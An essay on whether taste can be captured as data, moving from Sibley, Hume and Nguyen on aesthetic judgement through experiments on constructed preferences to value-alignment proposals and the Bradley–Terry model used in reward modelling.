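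What a person likes seems to follow rules more than gracefulness does. Many people know before tasting a soup that they will like it less if it contains coriander. Everyday experience like this supports Sibley, who called it "highly questionable" when the philosopher Arnold Isenberg claimed that no purely descriptive statement about a work would make us say in advance, "if it is true, I shall like that work so much the better".

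*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* takes Sibley's argument further, holding that the aesthetic qualities of even very similar works are incommensurable, so we have no rational basis for the comparisons we habitually make between them. Even if that is true, a listener can rank one Schubert song above another every time without being able to justify the ranking.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought that much of our knowledge is of this kind. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he began with the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". We can pick out a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi noted that police can still get at some of this knowledge by showing a witness pictures of many noses and mouths, because she can recognise the right nose even if she could not have described it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he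 had already observed that people can learn expert wine tasting only by example, through long practice under someone who has the skill.

Sibley describes art critics in much the same way. A critic who wants us to see that a painting is full of energy points to the flecks of colour, compares it to a fire, asks us to imagine the yellow a little lighter, repeats himself and waves an arm. None of this proves that the painting is full of energy, but it often helps us see it. Adults use the same methods to teach children which music is jolly and which is sad. On both accounts, people learn to judge without learning a rule, from examples that somebody else has chosen or commented on.

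### Hume's practised critics

David Hume had been more hopeful about settling disputes over taste. In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), he looked for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled", or at least a way to decide between them. He also voices a sceptic's view that "a thousand different sentiments, excited by the same object, are all right", which Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty* wrongly presents as part of his own account. He begins his answer to the sceptic by observing that nobody takes seriously a reader who puts the minor poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton.

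Hume thinks some people are better at noticing fine details. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. In Hume's version, one finds the wine good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other finds it good apart from a taste of iron, and everybody laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, a key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. Hume thinks a good critic has this delicacy, along with practice, wide experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. He takes the joint verdict of such critics to be the standard of taste.

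Hume's view contradicts Kant and Sibley less than it seems to. The key in his story proved that the wine tasted of iron, not that it was good. Hume believed that critics can discover general rules of composition by observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages, while Sibley would deny that such rules could establish that a new poem is graceful. But Hume's standard is the critics' verdict, which they can reach without being able to say why they agree. Anyone can record that verdict, and a record of what practised critics preferred is a collection of examples, from which Polanyi and Sibley thought people learn to judge.

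The usual objection is that we cannot tell who the good critics are without already knowing which works are good. Hume replies that whether a critic has practice or is prejudiced is an ordinary question of fact. Whether such critics agree with one another is also a question of fact, but philosophers tend to offer only informal evidence on it. In *Are ‘Matters of Taste’ Matters of Taste?* (2012), Michael Langford draws on 26 years as a consultant to Newfoundland's liquor board. He reports that professionals who taste clarets blind often write strikingly similar notes, and calls this "overwhelming evidence" of patterns in wine that tasters can discern objectively, but he gives no figures. Similar notes show that tasters agree about how a wine tastes, which is what the key in the barrel confirmed, but not that they agree about how good it is. Langford considers whether experts agree because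 they had the same training, but he dismisses this by appealing to objective criteria of quality, whose existence is the point in dispute.

Hume accepted that critics cannot settle every difference in taste. A man may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being mistaken at any age. Even a perfect panel of critics could not tell us which of the three a particular reader likes best, and to learn that we would need examples of her own choices.

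### Judging at first hand

The philosopher Richard Wollheim named the second claim the acquaintance principle in the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*. It holds that a judgment of aesthetic value must rest on one's own experience of the object, and that people can hardly ever pass such judgments on to one another.

In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen says he takes whatever pills his doctor prescribes, but he thinks there would be something wrong with concluding that Thelonious Monk's solo version of "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes" is brilliantly complex just because a jazz expert told him so. He also discusses Robert Hopkins's example of a man who has seen fifty abstract expressionist paintings, found them all pleasingly textured and rich, and infers that Mark Rothko's *No. 61*, which he hasn't seen, is too. The man has done all the reasoning himself, and his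 inference may even be a good one, but it still seems the wrong way to judge a painting. Kant could explain why, because if a judgment of taste expresses a pleasure in the object, a man who hasn't seen the painting has no such pleasure to express.

Yet other people's testimony is often reliable. If I have agreed with a critic about fifty films, her praise for the next one is good evidence that I will like it. In *Acquaintance Principle, imagination, and mental imagery*, Bence Nanay recalls forming an opinion of the television series *Squid Game* from a friend's long description and using it to decide whether to watch. He asks why we should read film critics at all if nothing they say can justify our judgment of a film.

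C. Thi Nguyen collects several answers from defenders of the principle. Aaron Meskin suggests that a recommendation is only evidence of how likely we are to judge the film good ourselves. Hopkins thinks that the requirement to judge for ourselves doesn't apply until we have seen the film, because we cannot meet it before then. Jon Robson thinks that it seems wrong to assert that a film is wonderful on a critic's word, but that it may be all right to believe it. This fits the way people talk. Someone who hasn't seen the film can say "I hear it's wonderful", but would seem to be bluffing if they said "It's wonderful".

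Conceptual art raises a different problem for the acquaintance principle. In 1917, Marcel Duchamp submitted a urinal to an exhibition under the title *Fountain*, and someone who has only read about it seems able to appreciate the joke. Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (2023) replies that such works do not threaten the principle once we qualify it properly. That may be right, but the principle was meant to cover aesthetic judgments in general, and each qualification excludes more of them.

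### Why people want to judge for themselves

C. Thi Nguyen argues that seeing for oneself is not enough. He imagines Brandon, who goes to museums only with an audio guide. Brandon looks at each painting the guide recommends, finds every detail it mentions, and accepts its verdict only once he can see the quality it describes, but he never looks for anything else. Kate thinks hard about every film she watches, but she declares *Justice League* boring without having seen it, because she has seen other films from the same studio and series. Although Brandon satisfies the acquaintance principle and Kate breaks it, Nguyen thinks Kate has a much richer aesthetic life because she does her own thinking.

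He therefore adds a second requirement, autonomy, which means that we should reach our aesthetic judgments through our own abilities. Good reasons for trusting an expert are enough in science, since no one can check every result, but in aesthetic matters we expect people to grasp the reasons for the judgment itself.

He attributes the difference to what we want from each activity. We do science largely to get correct answers. When we look at art, we also try to judge correctly, but mainly for the sake of looking, comparing and rethinking. He compares this to playing a game for fun. He and his wife both try to win their board games, but neither will secretly read a strategy guide, because a lopsided match would be dull. Settling an argument about the animated film *Paprika* by pointing out that 83 per cent of critics liked it would be a similar mistake, though reading those critics and then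 watching the film again would be fine.

C. Thi Nguyen's later paper, *Art as a Shelter from Science*, applies this idea to rules as well. Many philosophers agree with Sibley that we cannot infer that something is graceful but have to see it. Nguyen thinks this reflects a norm of our social practice rather than some mysterious fact about gracefulness. A crossword solver could look up the answers but doesn't, because that would spoil the puzzle. If Nguyen is right, people avoid judging art by inference, even when the inference would be reliable, because they would miss something they enjoy.

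One can accept much of this and still doubt the comparison with games. Someone who wants to hear what is good in Monk's playing has to listen to it, just as someone who wants to enjoy a meal has to eat it. She need not be seeking a correct verdict for the sake of the effort of reaching it. Martínez Marín finds in *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy* that philosophers still disagree about what aesthetic autonomy is and how much it matters. But whether people value the effort of judging or just the listening, a person who took every verdict from someone else would miss the experience, even if all the verdicts were correct.

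### Whether judging differs from liking

So far we have assumed, with Kant, that calling something beautiful is different from liking it. Bordonaba-Plou disputes this as part of an argument that cooking can be an art. Philosophers often say that calling something "beautiful" puts pressure on a listener to agree, while calling it "tasty" does not, but he argues that this difference disappears in many contexts.

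His main evidence comes from surveys. Florian Cova and Nicolas Pain described disagreements about the beauty of artworks, natural objects and people to about 80 students in Paris. Hardly any thought only one side was right. Cova and his colleagues then asked more than 2,000 people in 19 countries a similar question. Each participant described something they found beautiful and imagined meeting someone who disagreed. Only 7 per cent answered that one of the two was right and the other wrong, while 41 per cent thought both were right and 52 per cent thought it made no sense to speak of being right.

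These results are strong evidence against the idea that ordinary people believe there are correct answers about beauty. They are weaker evidence against Kant, who was writing about what we demand of others when we call something beautiful. A man may tell a researcher that there are no right answers about films and still be indignant when his favourite bores a friend. Kant also insisted that this demand is not based on evidence that people agree.

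Bordonaba-Plou analyses a quarrel on Reddit to show that talk about food can be just as insistent. Two users argue over whether celery is better than rutabaga, and neither ever qualifies a claim with "in my opinion". But they are plainly joking, and the exchange ends with a proposal to fight it out using the vegetables. The quarrel shows that people can talk about celery as if everyone ought to agree, but it doesn't show that they mean it.

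Langford's experience suggests that at least people with training can separate judging from liking. He mostly dislikes sherry, but as a professional taster he could still recognise a good example of a fino, a dry sherry. The wording of the question therefore matters when someone collects choices as data. Langford might pick the sherry if asked which of two drinks is the better example of its kind, and the other drink if asked which he would rather have. Where Bordonaba-Plou is right that people do not separate judging from liking, the wording will make less difference.

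### Stating a taste and predicting it

Sibley's paper describes a man who cannot see delicacy and wants to hide the fact. He works out some generalisations, by careful observation, about which objects other people call delicate, and he often says the right thing. Sibley says he "has not seen, but guessed". That is a fair reason not to credit him with good taste, but Sibley still concedes that someone with no sense of delicacy, and no adequate rule for it, can often predict what sensitive people will say.

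Sibley's examples help to explain why a programmer would struggle to write such rules by hand. Suppose that a collector likes slim vases with a pale glaze and heavy vases with a dark glaze, and dislikes slim dark vases and heavy pale ones. A programmer might draw up a checklist that awards $s$ points for a slim shape, $h$ for a heavy one, $p$ for a pale glaze and $d$ for a dark one. The two vases she likes then score $s+p$ and $h+d$, and the two she dislikes score $s+d$ and $h+p$. But

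$$(s+p)+(h+d) = (s+d)+(h+p),$$

so the vases she likes cannot both score higher than the vases she dislikes, whatever points the programmer chooses. The checklist fails because a pale glaze counts in favour of one vase and against another, which is what Sibley observed about colours in paintings. A program that learns from her choices can instead give a separate score to each combination, and with only four combinations it needs very few examples to do so.

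This collector could have stated her rule, since she wants the glaze to suit the shape. Real judgments depend on the exact curve and the exact shade, and nobody could provide an example of every combination. The program therefore has to predict her judgment of a new vase from its resemblance to old ones. Sibley gives a reason to expect mistakes: a failed painting in the manner of Degas may closely resemble a successful one in line and colour. When such small differences matter, the program needs more examples. Whether anyone could collect enough from one person is a separate question from whether she can state a rule. But Sibley also holds that aesthetic qualities depend on features that anyone can see or hear. If delicacy could come and go while every line and colour stayed the same, a program could learn nothing about it from pictures of delicate vases.

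Sibley denied that a description can oblige us to agree that a vase is delicate. A program that predicts such judgments would not refute him, even though it is a set of rules. If it has usually been right, we have good reason to bet that people will find the vase delicate, but we can still look at the vase and disagree.

Celine Nguyen says her training as a designer closely resembles machine learning, but that Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, has not written a short story she enjoys more than Lydia Davis's. This is one reader's opinion of the model's writing, and writing stories is a different task from predicting which ones she will enjoy. For example, a friend can know that she will love the next Davis collection without being able to write it.

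The acquaintance principle also allows prediction. Kate should perhaps not call *Justice League* boring before she has seen it. But a friend who says that Kate will find it boring is making a claim about Kate, and he can have excellent evidence for it without having seen the film. Meskin understood recommendations this way. The principle matters more when developers collect examples. If a rater praises a poem because she knows that it is famous, the record presents somebody else's verdict as hers, and a model that learns from it will be worse at predicting what she thinks of poems she has read.

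On C. Thi Nguyen's account, people can also use a prediction well or badly. Someone can use one to choose a film, then watch it and make up her own mind. If she instead accepts the predicted verdict and skips the film, she does what Nguyen warned against in the case of *Paprika*, and the loss is the same however accurate the prediction was. The machine need not have watched anything to make the prediction, and whether it could ever judge a film at first hand doesn't affect whether it was right about her.

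## What is lost when a person's taste is turned into data

A friend who predicts that Kate will find a film boring can be right only if Kate has a settled tendency to be bored by such films. Psychologists have found that people's likings are often less settled. Sometimes a person forms a preference while answering a question about it instead of recalling it, which is called a constructed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that preferences in general are constructed, and cite work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in support. If they are right, a list of a person's choices also reflects how the person was asked to choose.

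### How giving reasons changes a liking

Asking people to explain why they like something can change how much they like it. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it (MIT Press Reader, *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*). Those who wrote reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't. Giving reasons also moved students' choices away from expert opinion when 243 of them chose among college courses, with student evaluations of the courses standing in for expert opinion. Some of these students instead assessed every course on every attribute, and their choices also moved away from expert opinion, apparently because so much assessing made the courses seem more alike.

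Agreement with experts is a doubtful test of whether the students chose worse. Hume might have accepted it, but a student who likes a jam that the experts dislike isn't mistaken about what she likes. Wilson raised this doubt himself two years later in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), which granted that nobody has grounds to criticise people's choices as long as they are happy with them, and tested whether people stay happy with what they chose.

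Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters, two of paintings and three humorous. About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their degree subject and career plans. They all then rated the posters from 1 to 9. While the experimenter was out of the room, each woman picked one to take home as a surprise gift.

| Poster | Average rating, no reasons | Average rating, reasons | Took it home, no reasons | Took it home, reasons |
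|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet's water lilies | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh's irises | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Giving reasons cut the paintings' average lead over the humorous posters from 3.2 points to 0.6, and it put the balloon cartoon ahead of the Van Gogh. Only one of the 21 women who gave no reasons took a humorous poster, compared with eight of the 22 who gave reasons.

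Wilson and his colleagues think that people often don't know why they like something, so when asked, they give reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. Someone who enjoys a Monet may, when asked why, think only that a haystack is a dull subject and that some of the colours are unpleasant, and then adopt the lower opinion these reasons imply. Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that several psychologists doubted whether people have direct access to the mental processes behind their evaluations. If much of what a person knows about art is tacit, as Polanyi thought, their reasons will leave that knowledge out.

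About 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what price they would want for it. On a scale combining their answers, with an average of about zero, the women who had given reasons scored −0.26 and the others 0.26. Yet both groups had rated their posters about equally highly on the day they chose them. Wilson and colleagues infer that the women's original preferences returned over the following weeks.

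That is only indirect evidence, because nobody asked the women to rate all five posters again. The fourteen women who gave reasons and still took a painting scored −0.10, while those who took paintings without giving reasons scored 0.23. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but if the difference is real, picking the wrong kind of poster can't be the whole explanation.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

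Shoppers at a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, gave reasons for choices they had not made. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), 180 people compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar was two containers glued together bottom to bottom, with a lid at each end and a different product in each half. While one experimenter asked the shopper how much she liked a sample, the other closed the jar and secretly turned it over. The shopper then said which product she preferred, but when she tried it again and explained why she liked it better, she was tasting or smelling the one she had rejected. Each shopper made one comparison with the products switched, either the jam or the tea, and the other without a switch.

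Shoppers objected on the spot in only about 14 per cent of the tricked trials. In another 6 or 7 per cent, they said at the end that they had noticed, which the researchers counted even if the shopper had already been told about the trick. In about 12 per cent more, they remarked that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter than before, but didn't suspect a swap. In total, they detected about a third of the swaps. They detected fewer than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, or when one tea smelled of mango and the other of Pernod, an aniseed spirit.

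The shoppers said the samples were easy to tell apart, rating the ease at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Politeness is unlikely to explain why they didn't report the swaps, since the researchers revealed the trick before asking a last time whether anyone had noticed, and many shoppers were astonished. Those who missed a swap were also as confident in their choice as those in trials without one.

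To check whether shoppers missed the swaps because they didn't care much about jam, Hall and colleagues had promised half of them that they could take home the product they chose. The promise made no difference to how often people noticed a jam swap. With tea, people who expected a gift noticed 20 per cent of swaps, against 46 per cent for the others. The researchers suspect that some of those without a gift claimed to have noticed when they hadn't. They acknowledge that anyone would notice if their spouse were swapped after the wedding.

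The researchers conclude that if people accept the jam or tea they rejected as the one they chose, a choice does not simply reveal an underlying preference. The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A shopper who prefers cinnamon-apple may like grapefruit well enough not to complain, and people rated the samples they chose only about 7 out of 10 on average. To learn whether her preference was settled, the researchers would have had to let her taste both jams again on another day, without the swap. In the jam trials, shoppers who noticed the swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who didn't, as we would expect if strong preferences are more settled than weak ones. The tea trials did not show this pattern.

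The experiment is more worrying for anyone who collects explanations. A shopper who is secretly given the jam she did not choose may explain her choice by praising a quality that her chosen jam does not have. A researcher who did not know about the switch would have no way of telling.

### How much of a taste is settled

Neither experiment shows that people lack lasting tastes. The Monet had the highest average rating whether or not the women gave reasons, although averages don't tell us how many individuals changed their minds. Only smaller gaps between average ratings, like the one between the Van Gogh and the cartoon, closed or reversed. Knowledge may also make people's tastes steadier. Wilson had earlier found that giving reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot, and the same may be true of art.

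A question's effect on someone's preferences may not last. Hall and colleagues quote the consumer researcher Itamar Simonson, who holds that preferences produced by the way a choice is presented "often leave no trace" in later decisions. But they also mention a wine auction that used bidders' social security numbers as a starting point for their bids, and a theory in which such arbitrary influences can persist. They add that choice blindness can change people's later preferences when they choose repeatedly.

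It helps to divide a person's rating into parts,

$$r = t + q + e,$$

where $t$ is the liking she had before anyone asked, $q$ is the effect of how they asked, and $e$ is random variation, such as her mood that day. If she answers the same question many times, the random part averages out and we are left with $t+q$. More answers to the same question will never remove $q$.

Asking in different ways shows how much $q$ varies. In the poster experiment, women who wrote down their reasons rated the cartoon about 2.3 points higher, and the Monet about 0.9 points lower, than women who wrote about careers. We can't tell from this which version came closer to $t$, because there may be no neutral way to ask. The telephone calls are some evidence in favor of the ratings given without reasons, since those women were later happier with what they had chosen. A company that makes its raters justify every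 rating may therefore collect different preferences from one that doesn't, and perhaps less lasting ones.

The sum also assumes that $t$ exists. Someone who has never thought about which of two unfamiliar teas smells better may have no preference to report, in which case her answer depends on the question and on chance. We can record that answer, but we shouldn't expect it to predict what she buys next month.

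### Data made for strangers

Suppose a woman prefers the Monet however anyone asks her. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Limits of Data*, a 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that an institution that turns her taste into data will still lose much of it, because institutions make data for strangers. He borrows the historian Theodore Porter's definition of information as communication between people who don't know each other and so have no personal basis for shared understanding. Whoever prepares data for such readers has to leave out anything that makes sense only to someone who was there.

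Nguyen's own example is marking essays. As a philosophy professor, he gives every essay a letter grade and several paragraphs of comments. In the comments, he can judge an ambitious essay by its originality and an account of Aristotle by its rigour. He can pay special attention to the prose of a student who wants to be a journalist, and refer to conversations he has had with the student. A dean can't do much with thousands of such comments, but anybody can average the grades. An original but careless essay and a careful but dull one may both get a B, and they then count the same in the average.

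He thinks a measure loses more context as more people have to use it. English landholders once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers and the deer in the woods. Distant officials couldn't check such judgments, so centralised states came to prefer acres. The sociologist Jennifer Lena describes something similar in the arts. When the United States Congress worried about favouritism in the National Endowment for the Arts' grants, it replaced the experts' judgment with ticket sales, a measure the public could understand.

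Institutions also want procedures that give the same result whoever carries them out. Nguyen calls this property mechanical objectivity and points out that it isn't the same as accuracy. Anyone with a breathalyser can check whether a driver's blood alcohol is above 0.08 per cent, but some people are unfit to drive below that level and others are fit above it.

His argument is weaker when the data consists of people's choices. A breathalyser replaces a judgment about whether the driver is impaired, but when a clerk writes down which of two vases a collector picked, the collector has still done the judging. Recording the choice is mechanical, since any clerk would write down the same thing, but the result depends on a skill in judging vases that the clerk may not have. The note still leaves out why the collector picked the vase and what it was for.

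Nguyen's other main point is that somebody has to choose the categories before the data is collected. He takes an example from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's history of classification. The International Classification of Diseases, which health officials use to record causes of death, has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in nature, it has one entry for cliffs and another for everything else, including haystacks and trees. These categories reflect the interests of people who live in cities, and nobody can tell from the totals how many people died falling from haystacks.

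Someone has to choose the options and the wording even for a question that seems to need no categories, such as "Which of these do you prefer?" A viewer who is offered only blockbusters cannot show that she loves silent films. The wording matters for the reason that Langford's sherry illustrated.

Nguyen opens his essay with researchers who were developing an AI system to make "good art". They had trained it on Netflix data on how many hours people spent watching. Nguyen objected that art can move us or teach us something, while viewing hours may mostly measure how addictive a programme is. They answered that they would gladly use a better measure if he could show them a large dataset that had one. He thinks such a dataset is very unlikely ever to exist.

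He is clearly right about the hours. Suppose a viewer watches a two-hour film that she remembers for years, and leaves a ten-hour series running while she irons. The series comes out well ahead by hours watched, but if we ask her which she is gladder to have seen, she will name the film. We can represent that answer with numbers just as easily. The researchers counted the wrong thing. Many people's answers to that question would make a better dataset than the hours, though it would measure what viewers value, which some critics would still distinguish from good art.

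Nguyen says he is talking about data as institutions collect it, under pressure to work cheaply and at scale. Understood that way, his argument explains why the numbers institutions already have usually represent something other than one person's taste. It does not show that numbers cannot represent that taste, because a person's utility function doesn't have to mean anything to an administrator or be averaged with anyone else's.

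### When people adopt the measure

A simplified measure sometimes changes the person as well. In *Value Capture*, C. Thi Nguyen describes a relative's holiday in Europe with two friends who wore FitBits to count their steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

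He calls this value capture and gives three conditions. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings, often an institution, offer her an explicit and usually simplified version of them. She then adopts that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate her thinking in that part of her life. She may do this willingly. It isn't value capture if she aims for a step count but stops every few months to ask whether she feels any healthier, or if she takes her first values from her family and adapts them to suit herself.

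Nguyen's main evidence is a study of law-school rankings by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine US News & World Report began ranking law schools, applicants often asked themselves what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, because some schools prepared students for research, others for corporate work or local activism. Espeland and Sauder read applicants' online discussions and found that, after the rankings began, most applicants wanted to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Nguyen grants that some were only responding to employers, who also look at the rankings. It is hard to tell from the discussions how many were, since an applicant who cares about the ranking itself may write much the same thing as one who cares about getting a job.

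If value capture happens to taste, it will be hard to see in the data. Suppose a woman joins a film website and gradually starts choosing films by their average score. The score predicts her choices poorly at first, but after a few years it predicts them very well because she follows it. A developer who checks only how well the score predicts her choices will think it now represents her taste better, when her taste has moved towards the score. He could find this out only by comparing her choices with those she made before she joined.

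In the poster experiment, the women's new opinions seem to have faded within weeks, which gives some reason to hope that such changes wear off. But the experimenter threw away the women's written reasons, whereas a FitBit shows its wearer a new count every day, so the changes it causes may last longer.

Nguyen accepts that a shared, precise measure can be worth the loss when many people have to work together, as in cutting carbon emissions, but he thinks it isn't worth it in people's aesthetic lives. Two friends can enjoy the same museum for different reasons, so they gain little from sharing a measure, and each may lose a taste that suited her.

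### One person in one setting

The Canadian blogger Stephen Downes accepts most of this but thinks Nguyen defines data too narrowly. In his view, we lose context only when we combine data from many people in many settings, and we get it back when we look at a specific person in a specific setting. He also sees no need to fix categories in advance, and suggests that we collect all types of data and "look for patterns, not classes".

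A record of one person's taste does not need categories such as "jazz fan", and it does not have to be comparable with anyone else's. Suppose a man keeps a diary of the music he plays while cooking and notes whether he skipped each piece. If he always skips singers when he is following a recipe, a program can find that pattern even if he never noticed it.

The diary may not help us much in predicting what he would like at a concert, though. For that, we need either entries from concerts or an assumption about how the two settings are related. A single cook also produces few entries, and the usual remedy is to use other people's data, which brings back the combining that Nguyen worried about.

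Nobody can collect all types of data, either. The diary's designer chooses to record skipped pieces and not, for example, whether the man was humming. If he skips pieces only when his hands are clean enough to touch the screen, the pattern the program finds in his skips will reflect the state of his hands. Downes's advice removes the categories that people impose afterwards, but a program can still find patterns only in what somebody thought to record.

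### Notes that a program can read

Nguyen mentions that his university's grading system has a blank box where teachers can write whatever notes they like. These notes rarely reach anyone who makes decisions, because the system has no way of adding them up.

A response in the same magazine, *The Bondage of Data Tyranny* (2024), blames the design of digital databases, arguing that storing information as ones and zeros encourages people to think that concepts can be reduced to binary terms. But the comments were of no use to the dean because he would have needed months to read them all, not because of how they were stored. A computer also stores a teacher's comments as ones and zeros, and the student can read them back word for word.

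Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models, by imitating human text, may have learned roughly what many evaluative words mean, which would explain why they can often use those words appropriately. A developer who wants to know what a reader values can therefore let her describe it in her own words and give the text to a model, which can read it in minutes.

A person's notes on why they prefer something can contain information that their choices lack. Suppose that two listeners both prefer one album to another. One writes that she loves the drumming, and the other that her brother plays the bass. If a new album came out with the same drummer and a different bassist, we would recommend it to the first listener but have no particular reason to recommend it to the second. We couldn't have learned this from their choice between the original two albums, because they chose the same one.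 Further choices could have revealed the difference, but reading a short note is quicker.

The psychological experiments show how a person's explanations can misrepresent their taste. If the woman who enjoys a Monet can only put into words her complaints about its haystack, a model would infer from her note that she dislikes the painting. Even a perfect reader would make this mistake, because the note leaves out her enjoyment. Writing the note may also change what she chooses next, which a developer could avoid by asking for the choice before the explanation. Even then, as the shoppers in Lund showed, people can fluently explain a choice without remembering what they chose, so it would be rash to let the explanation overrule the choice.

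Some context will also be missing. If Nguyen writes "you've fixed what we talked about in class", a model that wasn't given a record of the class can't tell what the student fixed. Such records would help, but a student may reasonably not want them kept. More is lost if the dean asks the model to turn every set of comments into a mark out of ten, since the original essay and the careful one may both get a seven. Nguyen expected the notes to go to waste partly because of the work of reading them and partly because the dean wanted a single number. The model removes that work, but it also makes it easier for the dean to get the number.

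### Recording reasons in place of choices

Some AI researchers want to represent the reasons behind people's choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it shows that a person favours one thing over another but not why. They contrast it with "thick" concepts such as beauty, humour and health, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. They argue that without knowing the reasons, we are unlikely to predict a person's preferences among new options in ways that she would endorse.

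One proposal is to model a decision in three stages. Suppose a reader is choosing between two novels for a train journey. She first evaluates each novel separately for humour, beauty of style and whatever else she cares about. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, perhaps giving humour more weight because she is tired. If she can't weigh them, the model leaves the novels unranked, whereas a single score would have forced an order on them. Finally, she picks one. The same reader may choose differently on a quiet Sunday, and in the model, this can be explained as a change in the weights while her sense of humour stays the same.

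Someone still has to find out which concepts she uses, and those concepts could become another set of categories fixed in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against treating such concepts as simple features. Judging whether a research paper is novel, for example, requires comparing it with what the field already knows. If Sibley is right about grace and delicacy, no list of visible features can determine whether something is graceful or delicate either, so the model would have to learn these concepts from examples. The three stages would then organise the preference data without replacing it.

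The same researchers think that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Such a standard could forbid a film service from keeping viewers up until three in the morning, but the service would still need data about a particular viewer's taste to predict which film she would enjoy.

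*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further by arguing that choices mix values with impulse, addiction and social pressure. If someone puts her career before her friends, her choice looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. Asking more questions doesn't automatically help, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about. To find out whether a person values integrity, you have to ask about cases such as telling a hurtful truth, and you won't think of those unless you already have some idea of what integrity is.

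Edelman and colleagues don't think plain text is enough either. An assistant told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and the instruction doesn't specify which. A model that reads "I like playful prose" has to guess whether that includes a thriller full of puns. Edelman and colleagues also worry that, after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to separate what a user would have said herself from the system's suggestions that she accepted. The jam experiment makes this worry more serious, because people who accept a jam they have just rejected may also accept a slightly wrong summary of their taste.

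Edelman and his colleagues propose giving values a definite structure instead. They discuss a method by Oliver Klingefjord and others in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If an interviewee begins with a slogan, the model asks what she would pay attention to in choosing the words, such as whether they are kind or supportive. The method records these criteria as her values unless she cares about them only as a means to something else. Edelman and his colleagues admit that work of this kind is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

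The proposal has a more basic limitation for representing taste, which is that Edelman and his colleagues want to separate values from "other signals", such as tastes, fleeting fads and addictions. This suits their aim of making institutions respond to what people care about on reflection, but it would filter out a liking for cardamom pastry along with the addictions. Some aesthetic criteria might survive. A reader who pays attention to whether a novelist is fair to her minor characters may well think that this is part of reading well, not just a means to something else. But the method has no place for the same reader's simple liking for novels set by the sea.

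Her choices would easily show her liking for the sea, so a better record would keep her choices, notes and criteria together and use each to check the others. It would still go out of date eventually. Nguyen thinks people should keep revising what they value as they see more of the world. At twenty, Hume's reader could have told an interviewer at length what he loved in Ovid, but not that he would later prefer Tacitus.

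## How learning from comparisons turns preferences into a score

Most developers who train language models on people's preferences use only the choices raters make between pairs of answers. The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for any answer, including answers nobody has compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters work under time pressure, follow instructions, and may favor a confident answer even when it is wrong.

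### From choices to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score $r$ and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}.$$

If A and B have equal scores, the chance of A being chosen is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A is one point ahead and 95 per cent if A is three points ahead. If a listener picks jazz over folk 90 per cent of the time, jazz must score about 2.2 points higher than folk (the natural logarithm of 9).

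To find the scores, a developer starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them to reduce a total called the loss,

$$L = -\sum_i \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B_i)-r(A_i)}},$$

where $A_i$ is the option that the rater chose in the $i$-th comparison and $B_i$ is the one she rejected. Each term is small if the scores made her choice likely and large if they made it unlikely. With a gap of 2.2, each of the listener's jazz choices adds 0.11 to the loss and each folk choice adds 2.30, for an average of 0.33. With no gap, the average would be 0.69. With a gap of 5 it would be 0.51, because the occasional folk choice would add so much. The loss is lowest when the predicted frequency matches the real one.

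A reward model for text is often a language model with a different last layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, explains that developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons. The network can score answers that no rater has seen because of what it has learned about language.

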